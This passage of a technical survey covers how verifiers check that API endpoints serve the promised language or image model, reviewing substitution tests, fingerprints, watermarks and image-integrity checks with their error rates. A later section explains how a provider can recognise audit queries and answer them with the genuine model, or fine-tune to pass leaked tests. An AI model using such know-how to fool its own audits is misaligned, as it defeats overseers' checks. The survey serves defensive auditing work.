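Suppose the model assigns "sunny", "cold" and "purple" probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. Their surprisals are 0.41, 1.41 and 2.41, with an expected value of 0.83 and a standard deviation of 0.65. The one-word answer "purple" scores (2.41 − 0.83)/0.65, or 2.4, and "sunny" scores about −0.65. Scores of answers that the model generated at temperature *T* average about zero, with a standard deviation of about one.

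The verifier doesn't know the endpoint's temperature, so it has to estimate it. An endpoint with a lower temperature than the verifier assumed returns likely tokens more often, which pulls its scores below zero. The verifier tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero. This single "effective" temperature also accounts for part of the effect of penalties, cutoffs and system prompts, but it hides a little of the evidence of substitution. In one test, replacing 10% of the answers raised the fitted temperature from 0.50 to 0.57.

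The verifier then counts the answers that still score above 3. If the scores followed a normal distribution, an honest endpoint would produce about 0.3 such answers in 200. To set a realistic threshold, the team ran the promised model locally under 16 to 19 legitimate settings, including several temperatures and cutoffs, a default system prompt, penalties, and weights stored in 8-bit and 4-bit formats. They simulated 2,000 honest audits under each setting, found the count that 95% of them did not exceed, and used the highest of these counts.

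The thresholds were between 5 and 8. At 10% substitution, about 20 of 200 answers come from the other model. At least eight answers in the batch must stand out to exceed a threshold of 7. The composite null accounts for part of the gap between 0.3 and 7.

A variant of the method fits the temperature by maximum likelihood, which gives more weight to long and unpredictable answers. The fitted temperatures were almost the same, but with penalties, more of the honest answers had high scores. In one test, this raised the threshold from 5 to 10 and cut detection power from 69% to 6%.

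### What API-TAIL detected and missed

The team tested endpoints for two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. They used short answers of up to 30 tokens at a requested temperature of 0.5, and longer answers of up to 400 tokens at each provider's default settings. With 200 requests per audit, the highest false-alarm rate among the 26 honest endpoints was 6.9%, below the team's limit of 10%.

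The team classed endpoints as honest based on the providers' documentation and a short check that the endpoint obeyed the requested temperature. It set aside ten endpoints that used 4-bit floating-point weights, added a documented system prompt or ignored the temperature. Six of these ten failed more than 10% of audits with short or long answers. One that openly added its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, even though the test's legitimate settings included a default system prompt. A verifier would need to add each provider's actual prompt to those settings.

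The table shows power when another model supplied 10% of 200 answers.

| Promised model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B, a mixture-of-experts model | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller model | 83% | 99% |
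| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B, a mixture-of-experts model | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

The first two rows involve the same older model, Qwen3.6-27B. With long answers, the test usually detected the model when another provider served it, but never when the developer's own platform did. More requests didn't help, and power was only 7% even when the older model supplied a quarter of 400 answers. The test counts only answers that are too surprising, so conservative default settings on the developer's platform could have hidden the older model. The team didn't test this explanation. The result shows that power depends on how a provider serves the substitute as well as on which model it is.

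Mei and colleagues built their mixtures by combining the substitute's answers from real APIs with genuine answers from their own copy of the model at the default settings. The power figures therefore may not hold for a provider that mixes in a substitute while also using its own penalties or system prompt.

The composite null was necessary. When the team removed penalties from the set of legitimate settings, the false-alarm rate at the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose to 26.9% on short answers. Fitting the temperature was just as important, since power fell to zero without it in three of the four combinations of model and answer length. The team also calibrated adapted versions of the MMD and rank-based tests over the same settings, but neither had any power against 10% substitution on short answers. MMD usually uses more answers per prompt than it had in those tests, but it also had zero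 power in a separate Qwen trial with ten per prompt.

An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. Verifiers could therefore do such audits routinely, but only on models whose weights they can run.

### Watching one endpoint over time

A verifier does not need a list of legitimate settings if it compares an endpoint's current behavior with its past behavior. Undocumented settings then cause no alarm as long as they stay the same. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a service called Stability Monitor that makes this comparison every few hours.

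Each fingerprint takes 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts. The service turns the first token of each answer into a list of numbers and compares two fingerprints by their energy distance,

$$2E\|X - Y\| - E\|X - X'\| - E\|Y - Y'\|,$$

where *X* and *X′* are answers from one fingerprint, and *Y* and *Y′* are answers from the other. The distance is large when answers from different fingerprints are farther apart than answers from the same one. The service adds up the distances over all prompts and uses a permutation test to judge whether the total is unusually large.

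To limit false alarms over repeated tests, the service accumulates evidence as e-values. An e-value averages at most 1 when nothing has changed, so it has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20. When the accumulated evidence passes a threshold, the service reports a change and starts again with the latest fingerprint as its baseline.

In tests on a local server, the first fingerprint after each change detected a different model family, a newer version, a different serving program and a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit weights. Detecting a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints, or 14,400 requests. The service raised no false alarms, but the paper doesn't give the number of fingerprints behind that result.

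Results varied widely between real endpoints. In November 2025, almost every new fingerprint of the Kimi-K2 model at the provider DeepInfra triggered a change report, while the endpoint of its developer, Moonshot, showed no change. In December, the service reported a change at another provider, Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to a different hardware supplier after a machine failed. The report was correct, but the change came from the hardware move rather than a substituted model.

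### Identifying the settings themselves

For some verifiers, a change of settings matters as much as a change of model. *FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan et al., 2026) considers a regulator who has tested a model's behavior and wants to know whether a deployed system still matches the one tested. It defines an "instance" as the exact weights, system prompt and sampling settings, since each can change how safe the answers are.

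FLIPS prompts the model to write a random sequence of two words, such as "car" and "sun", then converts it into zeros and ones and calculates 57 statistics. Of these, 31 come from a standard set of tests for random-number generators. A classifier uses the statistics to identify the instance, since models are bad at producing random sequences in characteristic ways. At most positions, the models gave one word more than twice the probability of the other, so sampling had relatively little influence on the sequence.

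The 237 test instances came from 25 open-weight models and varied in temperature, system prompt and precision. Some had their safety training disabled. With 32 queries, FLIPS identified the exact instance 77% of the time. It almost always identified the underlying model, and its most common error was confusing one system prompt with another. Accuracy was 98% for instances at a temperature of 0.4 and 72% for those at 1.0.

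This shows that settings leave recognisable traces in text, at least when the verifier has recorded each possibility in advance. Recognising an unrecorded setting is much harder. With 10% of the instances left out of the reference set, FLIPS flagged 41% of the samples from the omitted instances as unknown, but only 23% of all its flags were correct. A regulator using it to look for undeclared changes would mostly be following up on instances already in the records.

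### Is undisclosed compression a breach?

Each of these tests depends on a decision about which changes a provider may make, and that decision differs among the works in this section.

| Work | Change of temperature | Compressed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mei and colleagues | Legitimate | Legitimate in 8-bit and some 4-bit formats |
| Zhang, Zhang and Qin | Outside the scope of the test | A deviation |
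| Richardeau and colleagues | A different instance | A different instance |

Zhang, Zhang and Qin leave out temperature because changing it earns the provider nothing when customers pay by the token. Compression, however, saves money. Their test flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers serving the same open-weight model, and they attribute this to differences in precision and low-level software. If every such difference counted as a breach, few providers would pass.

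Undisclosed compression is arguably a breach because the customer pays for one set of weights and gets answers computed from another. Compression that only slightly lowers average accuracy can also cause larger changes in a model's behaviour. Richardeau and colleagues cite studies in which quantisation made models' answers more stereotyped or more harmful, so a safety evaluation of the original weights may not apply to the compressed copy.

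Compression is common, and providers often disclose it. Of the 26 endpoints that Mei and colleagues treated as honest, 14 advertised 8-bit weights, four advertised 16-bit weights and eight stated no precision. A customer who chose an endpoint advertised as 8-bit has no grounds for complaint if it serves 8-bit weights. For the eight that stated no precision, the dispute is about what precision a customer should expect from the model's name.

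A larger sample can show that an endpoint's answers differ from those of the 16-bit model, but whether that difference is allowed depends on the contract or the advertisement. Until providers state their precision, a verifier can calibrate the same test twice, once counting compressed copies as legitimate and once excluding them. An endpoint that fails both times differs from every permitted version. One that fails only when compressed copies are excluded may be running a compressed copy, and the verifier can ask the provider which precision it uses before accusing it of substitution.

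## Checking image generators

An image generator can produce very different images from the same prompt. If an unmodified generator is asked twice for a lion, it may draw one facing left and another facing right. Almost every pixel would differ, so a check that compares pixels would wrongly flag the generator as modified. Images also take longer to produce than one-word answers, so large samples take longer to collect.

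### Where the randomness comes in

Most text-to-image services use diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture. A text encoder converts the prompt into a list of numbers, *c*. The software then draws an array of random values, $x_T$, and a neural network removes noise from it in a series of steps. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation*, describe the basic step, which has the form

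$$x_{t-1} = a_t x_t - b_t \hat{n}_t + s_t z_t.$$

Here $\hat{n}_t$ is the network's estimate of the noise in the current array, given *c*. The fixed numbers $a_t$ and $b_t$ rescale the array and control how much noise to remove. The last term adds a little fresh noise, $z_t$. Some versions set $s_t$ to zero, which leaves the initial noise as the only source of randomness.

If the API accepts a seed to fix these random values, the verifier can run a reference copy with the same seed and compare the two images directly, as long as the other settings match. *DefaultShift* (2026), which compares 14 accelerated image models with the originals they replace, uses the same seeds for both where the software allows it. It also generates at least 32 images for each of 192 prompts to compare features such as colour, background and lighting. If the API hides the seed, the verifier can only compare sets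 of images.

### Comparing sets of images

*PromptLA* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea of a two-sample test to images. The verifier sends the same prompt repeatedly to the endpoint and to the original model. Inception-v3, an image-recognition network, converts each picture into a list of features. The method fits a multivariate normal distribution to the features from each source and measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions.

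Two batches from the same model also differ by chance, and some prompts produce more varied pictures than others. The method therefore divides by the divergence between two batches from the original:

$$\beta = \frac{D(P \,\|\, Q)}{D(P \,\|\, P')} - 1,$$

where *P* and *P′* come from the original model and *Q* from the endpoint. If the original's two batches are 10 units apart and the endpoint's batch is 13 units from the first, β is 0.3. For an unaltered model, β should be close to zero.

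The choice of prompt matters because fine-tuning can change some subjects much more than others. If an attacker trained a model to draw one particular dog, a prompt for that dog would expose the change immediately, but the verifier doesn't know which subject to ask for. PromptLA searches a library of 50 prompts written by GPT-4:

1. The verifier picks five prompts at random and generates five images per prompt from each model in every round.
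2. From the fifth round on, a statistical test discards prompts whose average β is significantly below that of the best one.
3. The search stops when one prompt is left or after ten rounds. If the best prompt's average β reaches a threshold, the verifier declares the model altered.
4. Otherwise, the verifier tries another five prompts, until the library runs out.

The team tested two settings. The stricter one discards a prompt only at a significance level of 1% and uses a threshold of 0.25. The looser one uses 5% and 0.30. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 under the stricter setting. AUC is the probability that a check of an altered model gives a higher score than a check of the intact one, so guessing would give 0.5.

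| Model served | AUC | Average images per check |
|---|---|---|
| Fully fine-tuned version | 1.000 | not reported |
| LoRA trained by the team | 0.995 | 134 |
| LoRA downloaded from a public site | 0.945 | 551 |
| Slight random noise in the weights | 0.732 | 1,354 |
| Three times as much noise | 0.993 | 148 |
| Previous release, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.928 | 846 |
| Unaltered Stable Diffusion 1.5 | – | 1,645 |

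The AUC was 1.000 for every change to the three newer models, SDXL, HunyuanDiT and FLUX.1. Averaged over all 13 combinations of model and change, it was 0.969 with the stricter setting and 0.972 with the looser one. Cropping the images or compressing them as JPEGs had little effect. The tests did not include quantisation or pruning, the changes a provider would be most likely to make to save money.

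Zhang and colleagues don't report what share of altered models the method detects at their thresholds, and the AUC of 0.969 doesn't give that share. They do report that, for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the method falsely flagged the intact model 10% of the time at the stricter setting and 25% at the looser one, well above the usual 5%.

The search helps explain these rates because it selects the prompt on which the endpoint seems most different. An intact model also has to pass with all ten groups of prompts, so if each group had a 1% chance of a false alarm, the whole check would have a chance of about 10%. The looser setting has a higher threshold but discards prompts sooner, so its estimates are based on fewer images. The test for discarding prompts also treats overlapping measurements as independent. After ten rounds, a prompt has 55 values of β, all calculated from the same 50 endpoint images.

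The search still works better than picking random prompts and generating 50 images for each, which produced false alarms 58% of the time at the lower threshold and 35% at the higher one. A verifier could reduce false alarms further by running the entire search many times on the original model and setting the threshold from the results.

Honest endpoints take the longest to check because the verifier has to go through the whole library. At the team's speed of five seconds per image, 1,645 images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 take more than two hours. FLUX.1 took a minute per image, so the same number would take about 27 hours.

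### Prompts on the border between two subjects

A verifier who only needs to detect a different model can do so with far fewer images. In *Verify Claimed Text-to-Image Models via Boundary-Aware Prompt Optimization*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) used prompts near the point where the promised model's output switches from one subject to another. They blended the numerical representations of "corgi" and "bagel" and found that each model switched from dog to bread at a different point. Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced a mixture when the bagel's share was between 35% and 65%, while Dreamlike Photoreal did so between 60% and 75%.

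To make a test prompt, the owner uses the model's weights to find an eight-token suffix that brings an ordinary prompt close to such a border. The verifier generates ten images and finds the share *r* that no longer show the original subject. The score is

$$C = |2r - 1|,$$

which is 0 for an even split and 1 when all ten images agree. The endpoint passes if its score is no higher than the one the owner recorded.

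The method made the right decision 96% of the time on average over five models, but its pass rule doesn't allow for random variation. Suppose the genuine model changes the subject half the time, and the owner's ten images split evenly. An endpoint serving the genuine model then passes only if its ten images also split evenly, which happens 25% of the time. The reported results include no false alarms, but they appear to cover only one check of each genuine model. Comparing the two frequencies with an ordinary statistical test would fix the rule but would require more images.

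*VerifyPrompt* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) finds its test prompts by querying the models, so its method also works for closed models. It looks for a prompt that makes only the promised model generate an image of the wrong subject, and reports more than 90% accuracy. Its main scenario leaves out fine-tuned copies, on the grounds that a dishonest platform would earn little by substituting one.

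### A planted picture that breaks

Robinette, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Trigger-Based Fragile Model Watermarking for Image Transformation Networks*, extend the fragile watermarks used for classifiers to networks that take an image and return an image. In the main experiment, the network learns to reproduce its input unless the input has a small purple square in the top left corner, in which case it returns a solid green picture. Training reduces

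$$L = \text{MSE}(x, \hat{x}) + a \cdot \text{MSE}(w, \hat{x}_w),$$

where MSE is the mean squared error between two images. The first term compares an ordinary image *x* with the network's output $\hat{x}$. The second compares the green picture *w* with the output for a trigger image, $\hat{x}_w$, and *a* sets its weight.

To check the network, the owner sends a trigger image and correlates the output's pixels with those of the green picture. The response is valid if the correlation is above 0.95. With seven networks and three sets of images, the correlation was at least 0.998 before any changes. After one further pass through training data, it was usually below 0.05 and never above 0.55. Training the network to carry a different watermark also made the response invalid. Two durable watermarks, tested for comparison, survived all these changes.

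The loss has no term that rewards fragility, so the evidence that the watermark breaks comes entirely from these experiments. They didn't include pruning or quantisation, and even the lightest change in them was substantial, since the original training lasted only ten passes. An owner therefore can't conclude that the watermark would reveal a compressed copy.

The choice of planted response also affects how reliable the check is. When the response was a photograph of a flower, four of the seven unaltered networks scored between 0.90 and 0.94 because they couldn't reproduce fine detail, so the 0.95 rule would have raised a false alarm for all four. When the response was only a coloured patch, altered networks still scored up to 0.88, which is uncomfortably close to a pass.

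The paper's stated aim covers generation models, but all seven networks it tests give the same output for the same input, so the method doesn't have to handle a hidden seed. In a diffusion model, the planted response would have to appear whatever the initial noise, and the experiments don't show whether such a response would also be fragile.

### Secret pixels held by a trusted verifier

*SPRINT* (Yao and Juarez, 2025) describes a check, first released as AuthPrint, that judges images one at a time without altering the generator. Before the service goes online, a trusted verifier uses a secret key to choose 32 of the 196,608 colour values in a 256-by-256-pixel image. The verifier then generates many images with the genuine model and trains a second network to predict those 32 values from the whole image. This network compresses the image to 512 numbers before predicting, so it can't simply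 copy the values and has to learn how pixels in the genuine model's images relate to one another.

When a new image arrives, the verifier measures the prediction error,

$$e(x) = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{i=1}^{32} (\hat{x}_i - x_i)^2,$$

where $x_i$ is an actual colour value and $\hat{x}_i$ the prediction. Images from another generator follow slightly different patterns, which should raise the error. The verifier sets the threshold using only images from the genuine model, for example at the level that 95% of them stay below.

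Yao and Juarez tested this on six closely related StyleGAN2 face generators, which differed only in the number of training photographs and in how the developers varied them during training. Like diffusion models, StyleGAN2 starts from random noise. At the 95% threshold, the check flagged 5.0% of genuine images and 97.8% of images from the other five generators. At a 99% threshold, it flagged 1.0% and 96.6%. Some pairs were harder to separate than average, especially those that differed mainly in the number of photographs.

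Testing several images would be more reliable than testing one. If errors were independent, a verifier who used the 99% threshold and flagged an endpoint only when at least two of three images failed would wrongly flag an honest endpoint about 0.03% of the time and catch an average substitute 99.7% of the time.

The verifier doesn't need weights or seeds, but it needs unrestricted access to the genuine model during preparation. If the provider supplies that access, the provider could substitute another model from the start, and the verifier would certify the wrong one. Customers must also trust the verifier to keep the key secret. In a related task, identifying which of 12 generators made an image, attackers disguised the source 0.5% of the time when they didn't know the secret positions and 69% of the time when they knew all 32. Yao and Juarez did not test such attacks on the check of a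 single claimed model.

The SPRINT experiments use only face generators, but text-to-image services produce many other kinds of images. Yao and Juarez warn that error rates can shift when the kind of image changes. A threshold set on faces might wrongly flag the advertised model when it generates landscapes.

The three integrity checks suit different verifiers:

| | PromptLA | Trigger watermark | SPRINT |
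|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the original model | Generates images with it during the check | Trains it before release | Generates many images with it before the service starts |
| Access to the endpoint | Repeated text prompts | Must accept a trigger image | Finished images only |
| Changes the model | No | Yes | No |
| Hidden seeds | Tolerates them by comparing sets of images | Not tested, since the networks used no random noise | Tolerates them by scoring each image separately |

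For a text-to-image service with hidden seeds, PromptLA has the most relevant evidence, although it raises false alarms and needs far more images from the endpoint than SPRINT. SPRINT is better suited to a service that generates one kind of picture.

### Prompts that always give nearly the same picture

Huang and colleagues avoid the problem of hidden seeds by finding prompts for which a diffusion model generates nearly the same image from every seed, often because it has memorised a training image. The owner can find these prompts by looking for training examples on which the model makes unusually small errors.

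The verifier sends four such prompts four times each and measures how similar the pictures for each prompt are. A statistical test compares the average similarity with that of the original model's pictures for 50 ordinary prompts. A p-value below 0.0001 counts as a match.

These prompts identify a model even after considerable changes. A copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with its weights stored in 4 bits still matched, with a p-value of about $10^{-20}$, and so did one with 30% of its weights removed. Three fine-tuned descendants also matched, and the weakest match had a p-value of about $10^{-7}$.

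This makes the prompts good ownership fingerprints but a poor integrity check. One of the matching descendants was Stable Diffusion 1.5. Zhang and colleagues treat serving version 1.4 in place of 1.5 as a violation, and PromptLA can usually distinguish the two. The collapsed prompts would still reveal the substitution of an unrelated model.

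## What happens when the provider can recognise the test

A provider that keeps a copy of the original model can pass any of these tests if it knows which queries are tests. It answers the tests with the original and all other queries with the altered or cheaper model, so the verifier measures a model that ordinary customers never use.

The damage depends on how often the provider recognises a test. Suppose tampering changes the label of a test input with probability *S*, and the provider recognises a share *d* of the test inputs. If the two are independent, a single query exposes the tampering with probability

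$$(1-d)\,S.$$

If tampering changes a test input's label half the time, the input exposes the tampering in 50% of queries when the provider recognises none of them, but in only 0.5% when it recognises 99%. Ordinary images, whose labels change about 7% of the time, would then be a better test.

### Why sensitive inputs stand out

Hoque and colleagues prove that test inputs can't be much more sensitive than ordinary inputs and also indistinguishable from them. Let $s(x)$ be the probability that input *x* changes label under a modification drawn at random from some collection. Let *D* be the average of *s* over test inputs minus its average over ordinary inputs. The best rule for telling the two kinds apart then has a balanced accuracy of at least

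$$\frac{1+D}{2}.$$

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of test inputs and the share of ordinary inputs that the rule classifies correctly. Random guessing would score 50%.

The proof is short. Let $P_F(A)$ and $P_G(A)$ be the probabilities that a test input and an ordinary input belong to some set *A*. A rule that calls everything in *A* a test has a balanced accuracy of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[P_F(A) + 1 - P_G(A)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + P_F(A) - P_G(A)\right].$$

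The average of a quantity between 0 and 1 equals the integral, over all thresholds *t*, of the probability that the quantity exceeds *t*. Therefore

$$D = \int_0^1 \left[P_F(s > t) - P_G(s > t)\right] dt.$$

This makes *D* an average of differences, so at least one threshold has a difference of *D* or more. If *A* is the set of inputs above that threshold, the balanced accuracy is at least $(1+D)/2$.

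For the steep-boundary method, 49.4% of test images changed label in the experiments, compared with 7.1% of ordinary images. The difference, *D*, is 0.423, which guarantees a balanced accuracy of 71.1%. Given 100 test images and 100 ordinary ones, the best rule for telling them apart would classify at least 142 correctly on average. The theorem holds for any collection of modifications, so the collection with the largest difference gives the strongest guarantee. With backdoors alone, the rates were 79.4% and 6.4%, which raises the guarantee to 86.5%.

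The theorem also limits how sensitive a well-hidden test can be. If no rule can exceed 55%, *D* is at most 0.10. A test input could still change label 17% of the time when ordinary inputs do so 7% of the time, so the theorem doesn't rule out a test that is both useful and hard to recognise.

### What filtering does to the number of queries

Hoque and colleagues measured how well a provider can recognise the tests from five fingerprint methods, across three network architectures and three image datasets. They used the 270 modified models from their comparison of sensitivity. They also calculated how many queries a verifier needs for a 95% chance of seeing ten changed labels when the provider filters out the tests it recognises. The third column of the table, calculated from the rates in the second, gives the share of test images that the provider must recognise before ordinary images become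 the better test.

| Test images | Changed label without filtering | Break-even recognition | Recognised, method known | Recognised, method new to the provider | Queries needed, method known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep boundary | 49.4% | 86% | 100% | 100% | at least 708,000 |
| Intersecting boundaries | 45.8% | 84% | 99.9% | 100% | 96,400 |
| PublicCheck | 29.4% | 76% | 98.1% | 54.4% | 4,082 |
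| MiSentry | 20.8% | 66% | 96.1% | 65.7% | 2,589 |
| Sensitive samples | 13.0% | 45% | 99.8% | 98.0% | 151,400 |
| Ordinary images | 7.1% | – | 1.2% | 3–4% | 221 |

Without filtering, the steep-boundary method would need about 30 queries and sensitive samples about 120. Against a provider that knows the method, each of the five methods needs at least ten times as many queries as ordinary images do. The gap is similar when the verifier needs only one changed label, which takes 42 ordinary images or 493 MiSentry images.

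The test images that the provider fails to recognise are also less likely than average to expose tampering. If recognition and sensitivity were independent, 0.82% of MiSentry's queries would still have exposed tampering, but only 0.61% did. Filtering has little downside for the provider, since it wrongly flags about one ordinary image in a hundred, and the customer who sent that image gets the original model's answer.

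The provider had not seen the test images in any of these experiments, so keeping the images secret is not enough if the provider knows how the verifier makes them. Keeping the method secret helped only with PublicCheck and MiSentry, the two methods that differ most from the rest. When PublicCheck was new to the provider, it recognised 54.4% of the PublicCheck images, well below the break-even point of 76%. The recognition rate for MiSentry was almost exactly at its break-even point. In the best case for the verifier, the provider had prepared only for MiSentry and the verifier used PublicCheck. The verifier then needed 66 queries to find ten changed labels, compared with 221 for ordinary images.

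The figure of 221 is an average over mild and severe tampering, so it makes ordinary images look more dependable than they are. After light fine-tuning of the last layer, only 0.24% of ordinary images changed label, so a verifier would need about 1,250 ordinary images for a 95% chance of seeing even one change. A verifier who uses ordinary images avoids the filter but loses most of the ability to detect small changes to the model.

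### Making the tests less conspicuous

Hoque and colleagues tried two ways to hide the tests, and both reduced sensitivity. The first was to tighten MiSentry's limit on entropy. On one ImageNet classifier, narrowing the permitted range from its widest to its tightest reduced recognition of the tests from 95.0% to 72.4%, and the share of images that changed label from 26.8% to 17.6%. If recognition and label changes are independent, this raised the share of queries that expose tampering from 1.3% to 4.9% despite the lost sensitivity, which is still below the 7% average for ordinary images.

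They also built a new method, MAZE, which requires test images to resemble ordinary ones in more respects. A provider that knew the method recognised 60.5% of its images. But in 26% of cases, MAZE found no acceptable change and returned the starting image unaltered. Excluding those cases, the provider recognised 76.4%. The altered images changed label 7.19% of the time, barely more often than ordinary images, because the restrictions had excluded many of the most sensitive images, those close to a decision boundary.

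Hoque and colleagues calculate that a verifier using MAZE needs 216 queries to get ten changed labels, slightly fewer than with ordinary images. That calculation leaves out filtering. If the provider recognises 76.4% of the altered images, the verifier needs about 900 queries.

Sensitivity explains only part of why a provider can recognise the tests. Sensitive samples had the smallest margin, a *D* of 0.059, which guarantees a balanced accuracy of just 52.9%, but the measured accuracy was 99.8%. Hoque and colleagues conclude that much of the difference comes from traces each method leaves when it generates its images. A method that left fewer traces might hide its tests better without losing as much sensitivity, although MAZE did not achieve this.

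Hoque and colleagues tested only image classifiers that return a label. When an API also returns probabilities, ordinary images reveal more about the model, so the verifier has less need for conspicuous inputs. But a real provider also sees when each query arrives and which account sent it, and the experiments did not include this information.

### Prompts that look like nonsense

Sensitive prompts for language models are even easier to tell from ordinary text. A common measure is perplexity, the exponential of a text's average surprisal per token. A perplexity of 20 means that the uncertainty per token is, on average, the same as in a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

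| Text | ESF | RESF |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text of 20 tokens | 20.3 | 21.7 |
| Optimised prompt of 20 tokens | 5,578,468 | 5,729 |
| Optimised tokens spread through longer ordinary text | 42.7 | 32.2 |

Bai and colleagues also tried adding a term to ESF's search that keeps each prompt close in meaning to the ordinary text it started from. This lowered the prompts' average perplexity to 65.8, about three times that of ordinary text. The detection rate was 27.6% with one prompt and 93.4% with five, compared with at least 43.4% and 99.2% without the term, so more natural wording reduced sensitivity here too.

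In the embedding method, both teams split the 20 optimised tokens into four groups and spaced them evenly through ordinary text, for a total of 100 tokens with ESF and 120 with RESF. The added text partly explains the low average perplexities. If the 100 ordinary tokens in a RESF prompt have their usual perplexity of 21.7, the 20 optimised tokens must have a perplexity of about 230 for the whole prompt to average 32.2. That is far lower than before, but still about ten times the perplexity of normal text.

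Bai and colleagues report that embedded prompts detect tampering about as well as before, but give no rates. Hu and colleagues give no rates for RESF either, and neither team tested its prompts against a provider that was filtering inputs. Bai and colleagues argue that cloud platforms look for harmful outputs and rarely care whether an input reads naturally. That is reasonable for an honest provider, but one that has secretly altered the model has a strong reason to check inputs for tests.

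### Audits with ordinary prompts

Readable prompts remove this problem, but they don't guarantee a good test. In April 2025, Cai and colleagues evaluated several audits based on text output and found most of them weak even when the provider didn't try to evade them.

Text classifiers did no better than guessing when trained to distinguish the answers of four language models from those of 8-bit copies. They were trained on 10,000 answers from each version, and their accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7% across 32 combinations of model, 8-bit format and classifier. In earlier research, the same kind of classifier had told different models apart about 98% of the time. When asked what they were, the models usually named their family or developer, but they gave the correct size or precision less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction from the provider could usually make them name another company's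 model.

The MMD two-sample test detected 8-bit copies of the smaller models less than 20% of the time, even when every answer came from the copy. It did better on larger models, but not when the provider randomly mixed answers from the original and the copy. Cai and colleagues conclude that substituting a fifth of the answers reduced the test's detection rate to 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate. By the inverse-square rule, making up for this would take about 25 times as many answers.

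Benchmark scores were also poor evidence. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. Some differences were larger, such as Llama 3 8B's fall from 20.4% to 15.2% on a set of mathematics problems. But benchmark questions are public, so a provider can prepare to answer them with the original model. If the provider also hides the temperature, it can blame a low score on the sampling settings.

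Exact matching under greedy decoding failed too. In a trial with 100 prompts and two models, the APIs' answers never matched those of a local copy.

Cai and colleagues concluded that no method based on software alone could reliably catch a determined provider. Later tests are better at detecting providers that randomly mix in answers from a substitute model. API-TAIL, for example, can often detect a substitute that supplies 10% of answers. But its experiments assume that the provider substitutes answers without regard to which queries are tests.

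### Ordinary-looking, secret and renewed

A verifier can make its test harder for the provider to recognise by sending the kind of queries that customers send. In the rank-based test, Zhu and colleagues use real user prompts and send each one only once. Repeating prompts can itself reveal a test, and both MMD tests and RESF repeat theirs many times.

The disadvantage is that the verifier can no longer choose the most revealing prompts. For a 4-bit copy of Gemma 2 9B, the rank test's power, averaged over all shares of substituted requests, was 0.39 on general conversation, 0.30 on mathematics and 0.14 on programming tasks. A verifier posing as a customer who only writes code would therefore have a much weaker test. Changing the kind of prompt didn't help the test detect 8-bit copies of Gemma or Mistral. Zhu and colleagues have not tried the test against a provider that knows exactly how it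 works.

*CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to coding agents, which read, edit and run code for a programmer. The auditor generates new coding tasks and runs them through a standard agent program, so the requests have the format of normal agent traffic. The method also uses a composite null, covering six to nine permitted settings for each model. Across 18 combinations of model, agent program and task set, its average AUC was 0.992, meaning that a substitute almost always got a more suspicious score than the genuine model.

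That result relies partly on extra questions sent outside the coding sessions, such as KBF's questions about obscure facts. With the coding sessions alone, the AUC for the substitute that was hardest to detect was between 0.35 and 0.55 for three of the eight models tested, about the same as guessing or worse. Lu and colleagues report that the method still works when a provider sends some of the sessions to a substitute. But if the provider recognised the extra questions and answered them with the genuine model, the auditor would have only the weaker evidence from the coding sessions.

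Even a natural-looking test loses its value once the provider has a copy. Ristea and Mavroudis warn that a provider could tune an altered model to repeat the old answers on tests it expects, which it might infer from public benchmarks and standard audit practice. Bai and colleagues simulated a leak by giving an attacker half of ESF's prompts. As the attacker fine-tuned the model to preserve its answers to those prompts, the detection rate with a single leaked prompt fell to zero, while the prompts that had stayed secret became only slightly less effective.

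A verifier should therefore use each prompt only once, as PublicCheck's clients do with their images. ESF's pool of 500 prompts is enough for 100 checks of five prompts each, or a little over three months of daily checks. Ordinary prompts are much easier to replace because nobody has to optimise them.

If the provider cooperates, the verifier can also delay revealing which queries are tests. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, have an auditor send requests like any other user's and demand proof of the computation only after receiving the answers. The provider must then choose a model for each request before it learns which ones it will have to justify. Suppose it cheats on 10% of requests, and each proof has only a 1% chance of exposing a dishonest answer. The auditor then needs

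$$N = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 0.1 \times 0.01)} \approx 3{,}000$$

requests for a 95% chance of catching it. Guo and colleagues assume that the provider can't distinguish the auditor's requests from anyone else's. If it recognised 90% of them and answered those honestly, the auditor would need about 30,000.

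## Log-probabilities, shared seeds, proofs and secure hardware

A provider can make its endpoint easier to check by supplying more than text, from a few extra numbers per answer to a server with special hardware.

| What the provider supplies | What a pass shows | What the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | The reported numbers match the reference | The provider, to report the numbers of the model that wrote the text |
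| Sampling with an agreed seed | The text is what the promised model would have written, apart from rounding | Its own copy of the model |
| Snapshots of the model's internal values | The promised model processed the text | Its own copy, and the provider not to have written the text with another model |
| A cryptographic proof | Specific weights produced the answer | The proof system and its software |
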